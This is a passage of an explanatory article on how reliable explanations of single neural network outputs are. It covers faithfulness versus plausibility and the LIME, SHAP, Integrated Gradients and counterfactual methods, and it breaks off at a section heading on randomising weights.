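# Whether human-readable explanations of individual neural network outputs are reliable

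## What it means to explain a single output

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that studies how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Some of its methods describe a system as a whole, for instance by listing which inputs matter most on average. Others explain a single output, such as why a loan application failed, why a scan came back positive, or why a chatbot gave a particular answer. People who have to act on an output or live with it want these explanations. A doctor wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis, an applicant wants to know what to change, and a developer wants to know what caused an error.

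The outputs of early AI programs were easy to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules it had actually applied to reach a given diagnosis. Neural networks contain no written rules, so by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. This has become harder as networks have grown.

### How a network computes an output

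A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that starts from an input in the form of numbers. An image is already a grid of brightness values, while a language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple further step, such as setting negative results to zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation for that input, and the next layer starts from it. Language models also have a step called attention, which mixes information between positions in the text. The last layer produces scores, such as one for each diagnosis or a probability for each token that could come next. A language model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

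A training program sets the network's weights, also called parameters, by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what any one of them means.

Yet someone who has the weights can inspect every step of the calculation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a network as a complete causal graph, meaning that its parts and their connections fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. The calculation can also be repeated to the last digit, provided the additions happen in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced nearly all of the variation between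 runs of large models to this order, which depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the machine handles at once. With those held constant, repeated runs agreed bit for bit, except in a few routines for compressed models, where the order of addition is random.

A large network's full calculation is too long for a person to follow. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the standard count of about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. That makes roughly 98 billion operations per token, not counting the mixing steps of attention. Someone who checked one operation per second, nonstop, would need about 3,100 years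 to get through a single token. They would still understand little about the output, because the operations aren't labelled with concepts such as income or tumours. Any explanation that a person can read is therefore a summary that leaves out nearly all of the calculation, and its value depends on whether the little it includes is accurate.

### Claims about the input, the inside and the training

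"Why did the model output this?" is an ambiguous question because an answer can concern the input, the inside of the network or the training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods along the same lines. A case from medical imaging helps to distinguish the three. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses at length a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images not used in training, but maps of the image regions that drove the predictions highlighted, among other things, the laterality marker, a small sign on the film that identifies the left or right side of the body.

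A claim about the input has the form "if this had been different, the output would have been different". Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual and the deliberate change a perturbation. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality marker between a positive and a negative image, and the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. This showed that the marker affected the result, and they didn't need to know what happens between the network's first and last layers to establish it.

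Describing the network's internal steps requires further evidence, for example that a certain group of units responds to the marker and passes on a signal that raises the score for infection. The swap experiment does not show which steps the network used, because many different steps could give the marker the same effect. To study the internal steps, researchers use tests similar to those on the input, but they overwrite activations instead of pixels.

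Explaining why the network has such a route at all requires looking at its training. Here the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so features of the source correlated with the diagnosis, and the network learned this correlation. Proving that a particular training example contributed to a particular output is much harder. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this requires retraining the model for every example, and if examples act jointly, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n examples to consider. Practical methods approximate the comparison without retraining.

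With language models, people also often confuse two kinds of sources. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a source that supports an output from a training source that influenced the model to produce it. A chatbot might make a correct statement about a drug and link to a journal article that confirms it, even though the model learned the statement from an online forum. The link is then good evidence that the statement is true, but no evidence of why the model made it.

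The claim a person needs depends on what they can do about the output. A refused applicant can change little except the application. The developers of the X-ray model had more use for the fact about training, because they could fix the fault by collecting better images but not by moving the markers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that "reasoning process" has no standard definition for a neural network. For a single output, it means how the model produced the output, or how the output would change if something else changed.

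An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose one program refuses loans and a second program, trained on explanations that bank staff wrote, writes a paragraph explaining each refusal. The paragraphs will read well because the second program was trained to imitate good human explanations, but nothing ties them to the calculation that refused the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of add-on text generator as their standard example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. A similar worry arises when a language model gives reasons for its own answer.

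The X-ray maps show the reverse. A map that highlights the laterality marker looks like a malfunction to a radiologist, since no competent doctor would diagnose an infection from it. But the swap experiment showed that the map accurately described the network. Anyone who rejected it as implausible would have missed the most important fact about that model.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model produced its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this helpfulness as a separate property, utility, and Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show why it cannot stand in for faithfulness. In it, a system colours the supposedly important words of a text. It colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong.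 Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the colouring doesn't show which words the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", that claim needs testing like any other. Many researchers once read attention weights, the numbers that govern how a language model mixes positions in a text, as a direct display of which parts of the text mattered to the output, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a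 defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model produced it. That may be worse than no explanation, because it gives the judge a reason to trust the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured in degrees, because a summary loses information and a critic can always find an input where it deviates from what the model did. The degree could be measured for a given model and task, for a region of similar inputs, or for a single input. The single-input measure is hard to get, but it is the one that matters here, because a method with a good average record can still be wrong about the refusal an applicant is appealing.

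### Why short and faithful is hard

A single output is hard to explain briefly because the parts of a network mostly don't each do one nameable job. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that single neurons often encode several unrelated properties. Single facts also tend to be spread over many neurons and layers. On one view of how a language model completes "the capital of Japan", some layers carry information about Japan and others about capital cities, and only the combination produces "Tokyo". An explanation such as "this neuron recognised the city" is therefore likely to be wrong in two ways, since the neuron also responds to other things and recognising the city depends on other neurons too.

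Inputs also affect the output in combination. Sun gives the example of a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots and "the most populous county in the USA" against a passage about Los Angeles County. Marking "Rodney" as important in both the claim and the passage doesn't show that the two mentions match, which is what supports the verdict. Hiding one word at a time has the same weakness. One could test combinations of words instead, but a twenty-word sentence has more than a million subsets.

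Chance also affects a single output. A language model computes probabilities, and in ordinary use a random draw picks each token, so the same question can get different answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, 100 times on each of a set of prompts that contained a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate. On eight of the prompts, which they picked because the answers varied, the model said yes in 46.3% of runs on average. Because of that selection, the figure does not show how unstable résumé screening is in general. But someone who saw a single "yes" on one of these prompts and asked for the reason would be asking partly about the random draw, since the network determines only the probability of a yes. Macar and colleagues conclude that one sampled text is an inadequate basis for claims about causes, and they rerun the model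 many times from chosen points in its text to see how the spread of answers shifts.

Finally, researchers have no list of outputs with the true reason for each in readable words against which to check explanations. They can inspect every step of the calculation, but the arithmetic alone does not provide those reasons, and human annotators cannot write them down, for the reason that Jacovi and Goldberg give. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Sun observes that each test rests on its own assumptions and that the tests' results can differ between tasks and models.

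### Two causes, each enough on its own

When causes are redundant, two explanations that sound contradictory can both be correct. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is present, and 0 if neither is.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| absent | absent | 0 |

A simple network outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing x1 leaves the output at 1, which suggests that x1 did not matter. By the same test, x2 did not matter either, although removing both lowers the output to 0. But if neither input is present at the start, adding x1 alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so x1 was sufficient.

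Both findings are true of the same output. Removing x1 shows whether the output needed it when x2 was present, and adding x1 to an empty input shows whether it could have produced the output alone. The two tests use different baselines, the reference inputs against which one measures a contribution. A reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which test a statement like "x1 was unimportant" is based on. If the model computed x1 AND x2 instead, the results would swap, so removing either input would change the output and adding either one to an empty input would not.

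Suppose that a lender's model refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, and that an applicant has both. Telling the applicant "Your income made no difference" is accurate in the sense that a higher income alone would not have secured the loan. But it would badly mislead an applicant who then waits for the default to drop off the record and applies again on the same income, because the model would refuse them again.

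The same pattern can occur inside a network and distort attempts to trace its internal steps. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a removal test would identify neither as a cause. The test would also miss two units that each push a third unit close to its maximum. In a related pattern, one component produces the effect and another takes over only if the first fails. Removing the first may then show little or no effect, or it may reveal the first component but not its backup. Researchers have found such backups in real language models. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of the simultaneous pattern in a large language model, and thought that causes in networks more often add up, so that removing any one of them has a measurable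 effect.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that, for networks in general, tests that knock parts out of a normal run cannot recover every branch of an OR, whereas tests that restore parts to a corrupted run can. The reverse is true for AND. Most existing methods only knock parts out. In their experiments with language models, the OR patterns typically joined backup paths for the same function, which fits the earlier findings. Real activations vary continuously and only approximate logic gates, but the advice to test in both directions is sound, and Mueller gives much the same advice.

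### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that even if all these difficulties were overcome, a fully faithful explanation of a model that is nearly always right would not necessarily tell us how the world works. Suppose a model predicts a disease, and the explanation shows that the model relies on a certain shadow on the lung. By their argument, it doesn't follow that the shadow is part of how the disease works. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Improving them can't make the inference valid, because neither one tests whether the explanation describes how the disease works.

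The X-ray study is their easy case. The maps showed the laterality marker in the same way as cloudiness in the lung, so telling a sign of illness from an accident of data collection required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for. Testing exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals, where the coincidence no longer held.

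Testing cannot always show which feature a model relies on. Oh and Jin next consider how a patient's body is positioned for the image, part of which kept a consistent relation to the diagnosis across both of the study's datasets. If one model reads position and another reads the disease, and the two go together in every patient anyone can examine, the models make identical predictions and no amount of validation can separate them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient is available. Someone has to create the case by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and either requires prior knowledge about the disease.

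Their last case removes the misleading feature. A model may match the world on every possible input and still compute its outputs differently from how nature produces them, just as one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table. Both programs are accurate, but faithful explanations of them would describe different procedures. If one program happens to work as nature does, a scientist who accepts its explanation will be right, but only by luck, because the other program would have been just as accurate and its explanation just as faithful. Oh and Jin grant that if designers build known causal structure into a model, a faithful explanation will describe real structure, but they object that the designers put it there.

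They still allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which other theory and experiments must then support. Their argument is about scientific discovery, and it doesn't undermine the more modest use of explanations to learn about the model itself, as when a faithful map showed what the X-ray networks were relying on. But it is just as easy outside science to mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. An applicant who learns that a lender's model gave weight to her postcode has learned something about the model, but not that living there makes anyone less likely to repay.

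## Explanations in terms of the input

The swap experiment on the X-ray networks tested a suspicion about one part of the image. Often nobody knows in advance which part to suspect, and an image has thousands of pixels. Feature attribution methods give every part of the input a score, which is meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) sorts these methods into seven families by their formulas. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all need a way to represent an absent feature, because a network that expects an income figure can't run if that figure is missing. They represent absence differently and produce different scores.

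### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A network that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply on inputs close to a given one, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on those nearby inputs.

Suppose a network sorts emails by topic. To explain its output for one email, LIME makes many copies of the email, often thousands, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The user limits the sum to a small number of words, K, and their weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead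 of deleting words. The baseline is therefore a missing word or a grey patch.

The formula for the explanation ξ(x) of an input x is

ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network and g is a candidate simple model. Each z is a perturbed copy of x, and z′ is the string of ones and zeros marking which words it keeps. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies closer to x, so L measures how badly g reproduces the network near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any g with more than K words.

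The best-known example in the LIME paper involves an older kind of classifier, not a neural network, but LIME treats both the same way. The classifier had learned to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of posts not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem was not visible from the accuracy figure, but anyone who saw the explanation would know what to fix.

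Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no choice of patches can express the reason, because the tone belongs to the whole image. If the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it. The fit on the perturbed copies will then be poor, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user how poor it is.

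The result also depends on which copies LIME draws and on how quickly the weight πₓ falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to the random draw, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The settings may matter more. Nothing in the network determines how wide "nearby" should be, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that changing the settings can turn a feature's score from strongly positive to strongly negative.

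### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which builds on several earlier uses of Shapley values to explain models. In SHAP, the input's features are the members of the group, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

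Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and one applicant has a low income and a recent default.

| What is known about the applicant | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Low income only | 30% |
| Recent default only | 40% |
| Both | 60% |

The effect of the income depends on when it enters the calculation. If it comes first, it adds 10 points, and if it comes after the default, it adds 20. Its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. The default adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, which averages to 25. Together they account for the 40 points that separate this applicant from the average. With M features, the value for feature i is

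φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Because the number of sets doubles with each new feature, software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

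Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The scores and the model's average output add up to the output being explained, a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. But they assume a way of running the model with features missing, and do not establish which way is right.

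In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output given the known features, so the baseline is a whole population. There are two ways to compute this average, and both have problems. One is to average over people who share the known values. Suppose a model uses income but not postcode. If people in a certain postcode tend to have low incomes, adding the postcode to the known features changes the average output, so the postcode gets a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which this method gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

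The other way treats the features as independent and fills the gaps with values from other people in the data. This avoids crediting features the model ignores, but it creates people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Such cases were absent from the training data, yet the network's outputs for them still affect the attribution scores for real applicants. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can make attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP hide what a model uses.

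SHAP is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if one drops the penalty for complexity and replaces the weights for closeness with this formula, where s is the number of features a copy keeps:

weight = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) × s × (M − s) )

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The formula gives the most weight to copies that keep almost every feature and to copies that keep almost none, whereas LIME favours only copies that keep almost every feature. A SHAP score therefore depends as much on the model's behaviour near the baseline as near the applicant.

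Averaging over orders also hides how features combine. The lender's model in the earlier example refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default. Suppose a second lender's model refuses only people with both. For an applicant with both problems, compared with someone who has neither, the Shapley values at both lenders are one half each for income and the default. But only the second lender would approve her if she fixed just one problem.

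### Integrated Gradients

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly, and a computer can calculate it exactly from the network's weights. The gradient alone can serve as a simple attribution, but it fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output rises with its input until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

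Their remedy is to follow a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, average the gradient along the way, and multiply it by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, so it is practical for images, which have far too many possible pixel orders to try them all.

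Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray as a dark area, so a map made with this baseline could leave out the area that a network used to detect it. Using random noise as the baseline helps somewhat, but the same paper suggests that there may be no baseline suitable for all inputs.

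Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline for both is 0, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

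*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from a baseline input and treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers alternative sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Even a valid uniqueness proof is useful only if the axioms describe properties the reader needs. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to change has no particular reason to want scores that add up to the difference between the network's output for their application and its output for the baseline.

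### Four explanations of one diabetes prediction

Rawal, Fu and colleagues applied four methods to one output of a neural network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and gives the patient's values. She was 37, had been pregnant four times, and had readings of 154 for glucose, 126 for insulin and 72 for blood pressure. Her body mass index (BMI) was 31.3, and her family-history score for diabetes, which the dataset calls the pedigree function, was 0.338. The network predicted that she was diabetic.

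| Method | What the explanation highlights |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Family history matters most and counts towards diabetes |
| SHAP | Glucose matters most and counts towards diabetes; BMI counts against it |
| LIME | Glucose and BMI count towards diabetes; insulin counts against it |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose and BMI count towards diabetes; blood pressure counts against it |

The opposite signs for BMI do not necessarily contradict each other. In a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If this patient's BMI was below the average in the data, SHAP would give it a negative score even in a model where a higher BMI always raises the risk. A method that measures what happens when her BMI rises would give it a positive score. It is unclear whether this happened here, since the model was not linear.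 But a doctor who read the SHAP chart to mean that gaining weight would lower this patient's predicted risk could easily be wrong about the model.

Rawal and colleagues trace such differences to how each method alters the input. In their account, LIME, the gradient and SHAP all come from fitting a linear model to altered copies of the patient's data. Adding random noise gives LIME, and shrinking that noise towards zero gives the gradient. Replacing features with their average values, with suitable weights, gives SHAP.

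*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) measures disagreement between explanations in several ways, such as the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same sign. The diabetes example shows why one metric isn't enough. The SHAP and Integrated Gradients charts each label four measurements and have three in common, so they look similar, but they give BMI opposite signs.

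Deng and colleagues compared maps from nine methods for one picture of a bird and found that they varied greatly. They infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful, because they assume that only one attribution can be faithful. That assumption is doubtful, because two scores that measure departures from different baselines can both be correct, like the two statements about x1 and x2 in a network that needs only one of them. A method can still measure incorrectly what it is meant to measure, and some metrics are designed to rank the methods (Rawal and colleagues' own metric ranks SHAP first for this patient). But the doctor has to decide what she wants to know before she asks which explanation is best.

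### What a score implies about nearby inputs

People often want to know how a small change in a feature would affect a model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues examine whether people can learn this from attribution scores, focusing on two tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as income, to get a better result. In spurious feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the output responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

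Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

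Two single-feature models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², are enough to show the difficulty when compared at an input of 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Input | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But raising the input to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. If the feature were income and the output a chance of approval, an applicant whose chance would rise with slightly more income would get the same positive score as one whose chance would fall.

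Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by proving that, for any score for a feature and any model behaviour close to the input, some model has both. This is because one can keep the model the same near the input and change it further away until the feature gets the chosen score. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many, since a feature that acts separately from the rest gets the score it would have alone.

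So no rule for reading the scores can be reliable for all such models. Suppose a rule uses the scores to predict whether raising a feature will raise the output. Its hit rate is how often it predicts a rise for models where the output does rise, and its false-alarm rate is how often it predicts a rise for models where the output falls. Across all such models, the rule's lowest hit rate is never higher than its highest false-alarm rate. Tossing a coin without looking at the model would do just as well by this standard, since both rates would be one half.

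The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The conclusion does not hold for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. The theorem also does not cover LIME or plain gradients. A gradient reliably describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

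Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this problem is confined to worst cases. The first is a mathematical result about a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under their conditions, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. The second is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and, for 20 test examples, changed features by up to 10% of their range to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

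The results for tables are stronger evidence than those for images, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, whereas people who look at an attribution map usually judge whole regions. A map could predict the effect of one pixel poorly and still highlight the right part of the image, as the X-ray maps did with the laterality marker.

The mistake also occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. In general, a zero score doesn't support that conclusion, because a feature can help in some combinations and hurt in others, and these effects can average to zero.

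Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, one can test whether a higher income would help by changing the income and running the model again. Their method for spurious features randomly changes the suspect features and checks whether the output changes. In one example, it tests whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, without ever flagging one that is not sensitive. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the approach suits narrow questions.

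Attribution can still help find those questions. LIME's list of odd words in the newsgroup posts and the maps of the X-ray images both suggested a fault that nobody had been looking for. If the calculation is accurate, the scores also give true information about the model, since they describe how the method divides the difference from its baseline, but they don't show what the applicant should do next.

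### Correlated features and retrained models

In a May 2026 preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In their terms, a ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it ranks every feature without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether scores add up.

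Their example is a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Since these are strongly correlated, a network can reach about the same accuracy by relying on either one. The random numbers at the start of training may affect which one it relies on. If one trained model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, any single ranking of the inputs will be wrong for one of the models.

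The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank the correlated features in opposite orders, which the researchers derive for features that play symmetric roles. Their estimates of the size of the effect need stronger assumptions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the features can't be told apart.

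Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions fit real models. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this doesn't make its scores informative about nearby inputs. The preprint by Caraker and colleagues misdescribes that theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

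The preprint is less relevant to a single output than its title suggests, because it deals with importance averaged over many inputs and compared across many trained models, whereas a refused loan applicant faces one model. An explanation can be accurate for that model even if the reasons would be different after retraining. But the applicant can't infer from it that the reasons reflect her case rather than an accident of training. Caraker and colleagues go further and warn that the reasons in a lender's refusal notice could change with the random seed. That is plausible, but a flip in the average ranking does not show that the main reason for any particular refusal would also change.

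### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of scoring features, one can tell a person what change would have led to a different result. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for the smallest change to the input that gives the output one wants:

find the x′ that minimises, for the largest λ needed, λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

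Here x is the actual input, x′ the changed input, f the model and y′ the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two inputs. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. Because features can have different units, such as pounds and years, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results.

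Suppose a lender approves applications with a score of at least 0.50. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 scores 0.42. For applicants like her, each additional £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, and each £1,000 reduction in debt adds 0.02. The table lists three ways for her to reach 0.50. The last two columns give their distance from her actual application under two assumptions about how much income and debt typically vary.

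| Income | Debt | Score | Distance if income varies by £8,000 and debt by £2,000 | Distance if both vary by £4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £38,000 | £8,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| £30,000 | £4,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| £34,000 | £6,000 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the first assumption, the explanation would be that she would have got the loan with an income of £38,000, and with the second, that she would have got it with a debt of £4,000. Both statements are true of the same model, and they differ only because the measure of distance has changed.

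Anyone who can run the model can check each of these statements by running it on the changed application. The check doesn't require averaging over imaginary applicants or deciding how to divide credit. A counterfactual is also one form of the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, because it answers a definite question by running the model. Counterfactuals also distinguish the two lenders that Shapley values could not, because a valid counterfactual has to fix both problems at one lender and only one at the other.

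The check covers only the changed input. If the model behaved like g in the one-feature example, a person could be approved at one income and refused at a higher one, so an applicant who expects to earn £45,000 would need to ask about that exact income. The statement also assumes that nothing else changes, but other things may. A new job that pays £8,000 more might reset the number of years with the same employer, and the lender might have replaced the model by the time she applies again. For images, the smallest change that alters the output may be to scattered pixels and invisible to people, so describing it would be accurate but useless as an explanation.

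There are usually many true counterfactuals because there are many ways to cross a threshold. In the loan example, any combination of higher income and lower debt that adds 0.08 to the score would reverse the decision, and a real application has more than two features. The model doesn't determine which of these changes to present, so whoever writes the explanation has to decide. They could choose the change that is easiest for the applicant, or show her several. A lender could also tell an applicant that she needed £8,000 more in income, a claim she could verify with access to the model, without mentioning that the same application from a different postcode would have been approved.

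## How explanations of the input are tested

Researchers can check a counterfactual by running the model once. Attribution scores are harder to check, because a score of 15 points for income does not correspond to any single run. Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, by changing something that should matter if the explanation is faithful, such as the network's weights or the words the explanation highlights, and measuring what happens. Some of these tests measure a method's average performance over thousands of inputs. Others give a result for one explanation of one output, but that result depends on choices about the test that the network does not determine.

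### Randomising the weights

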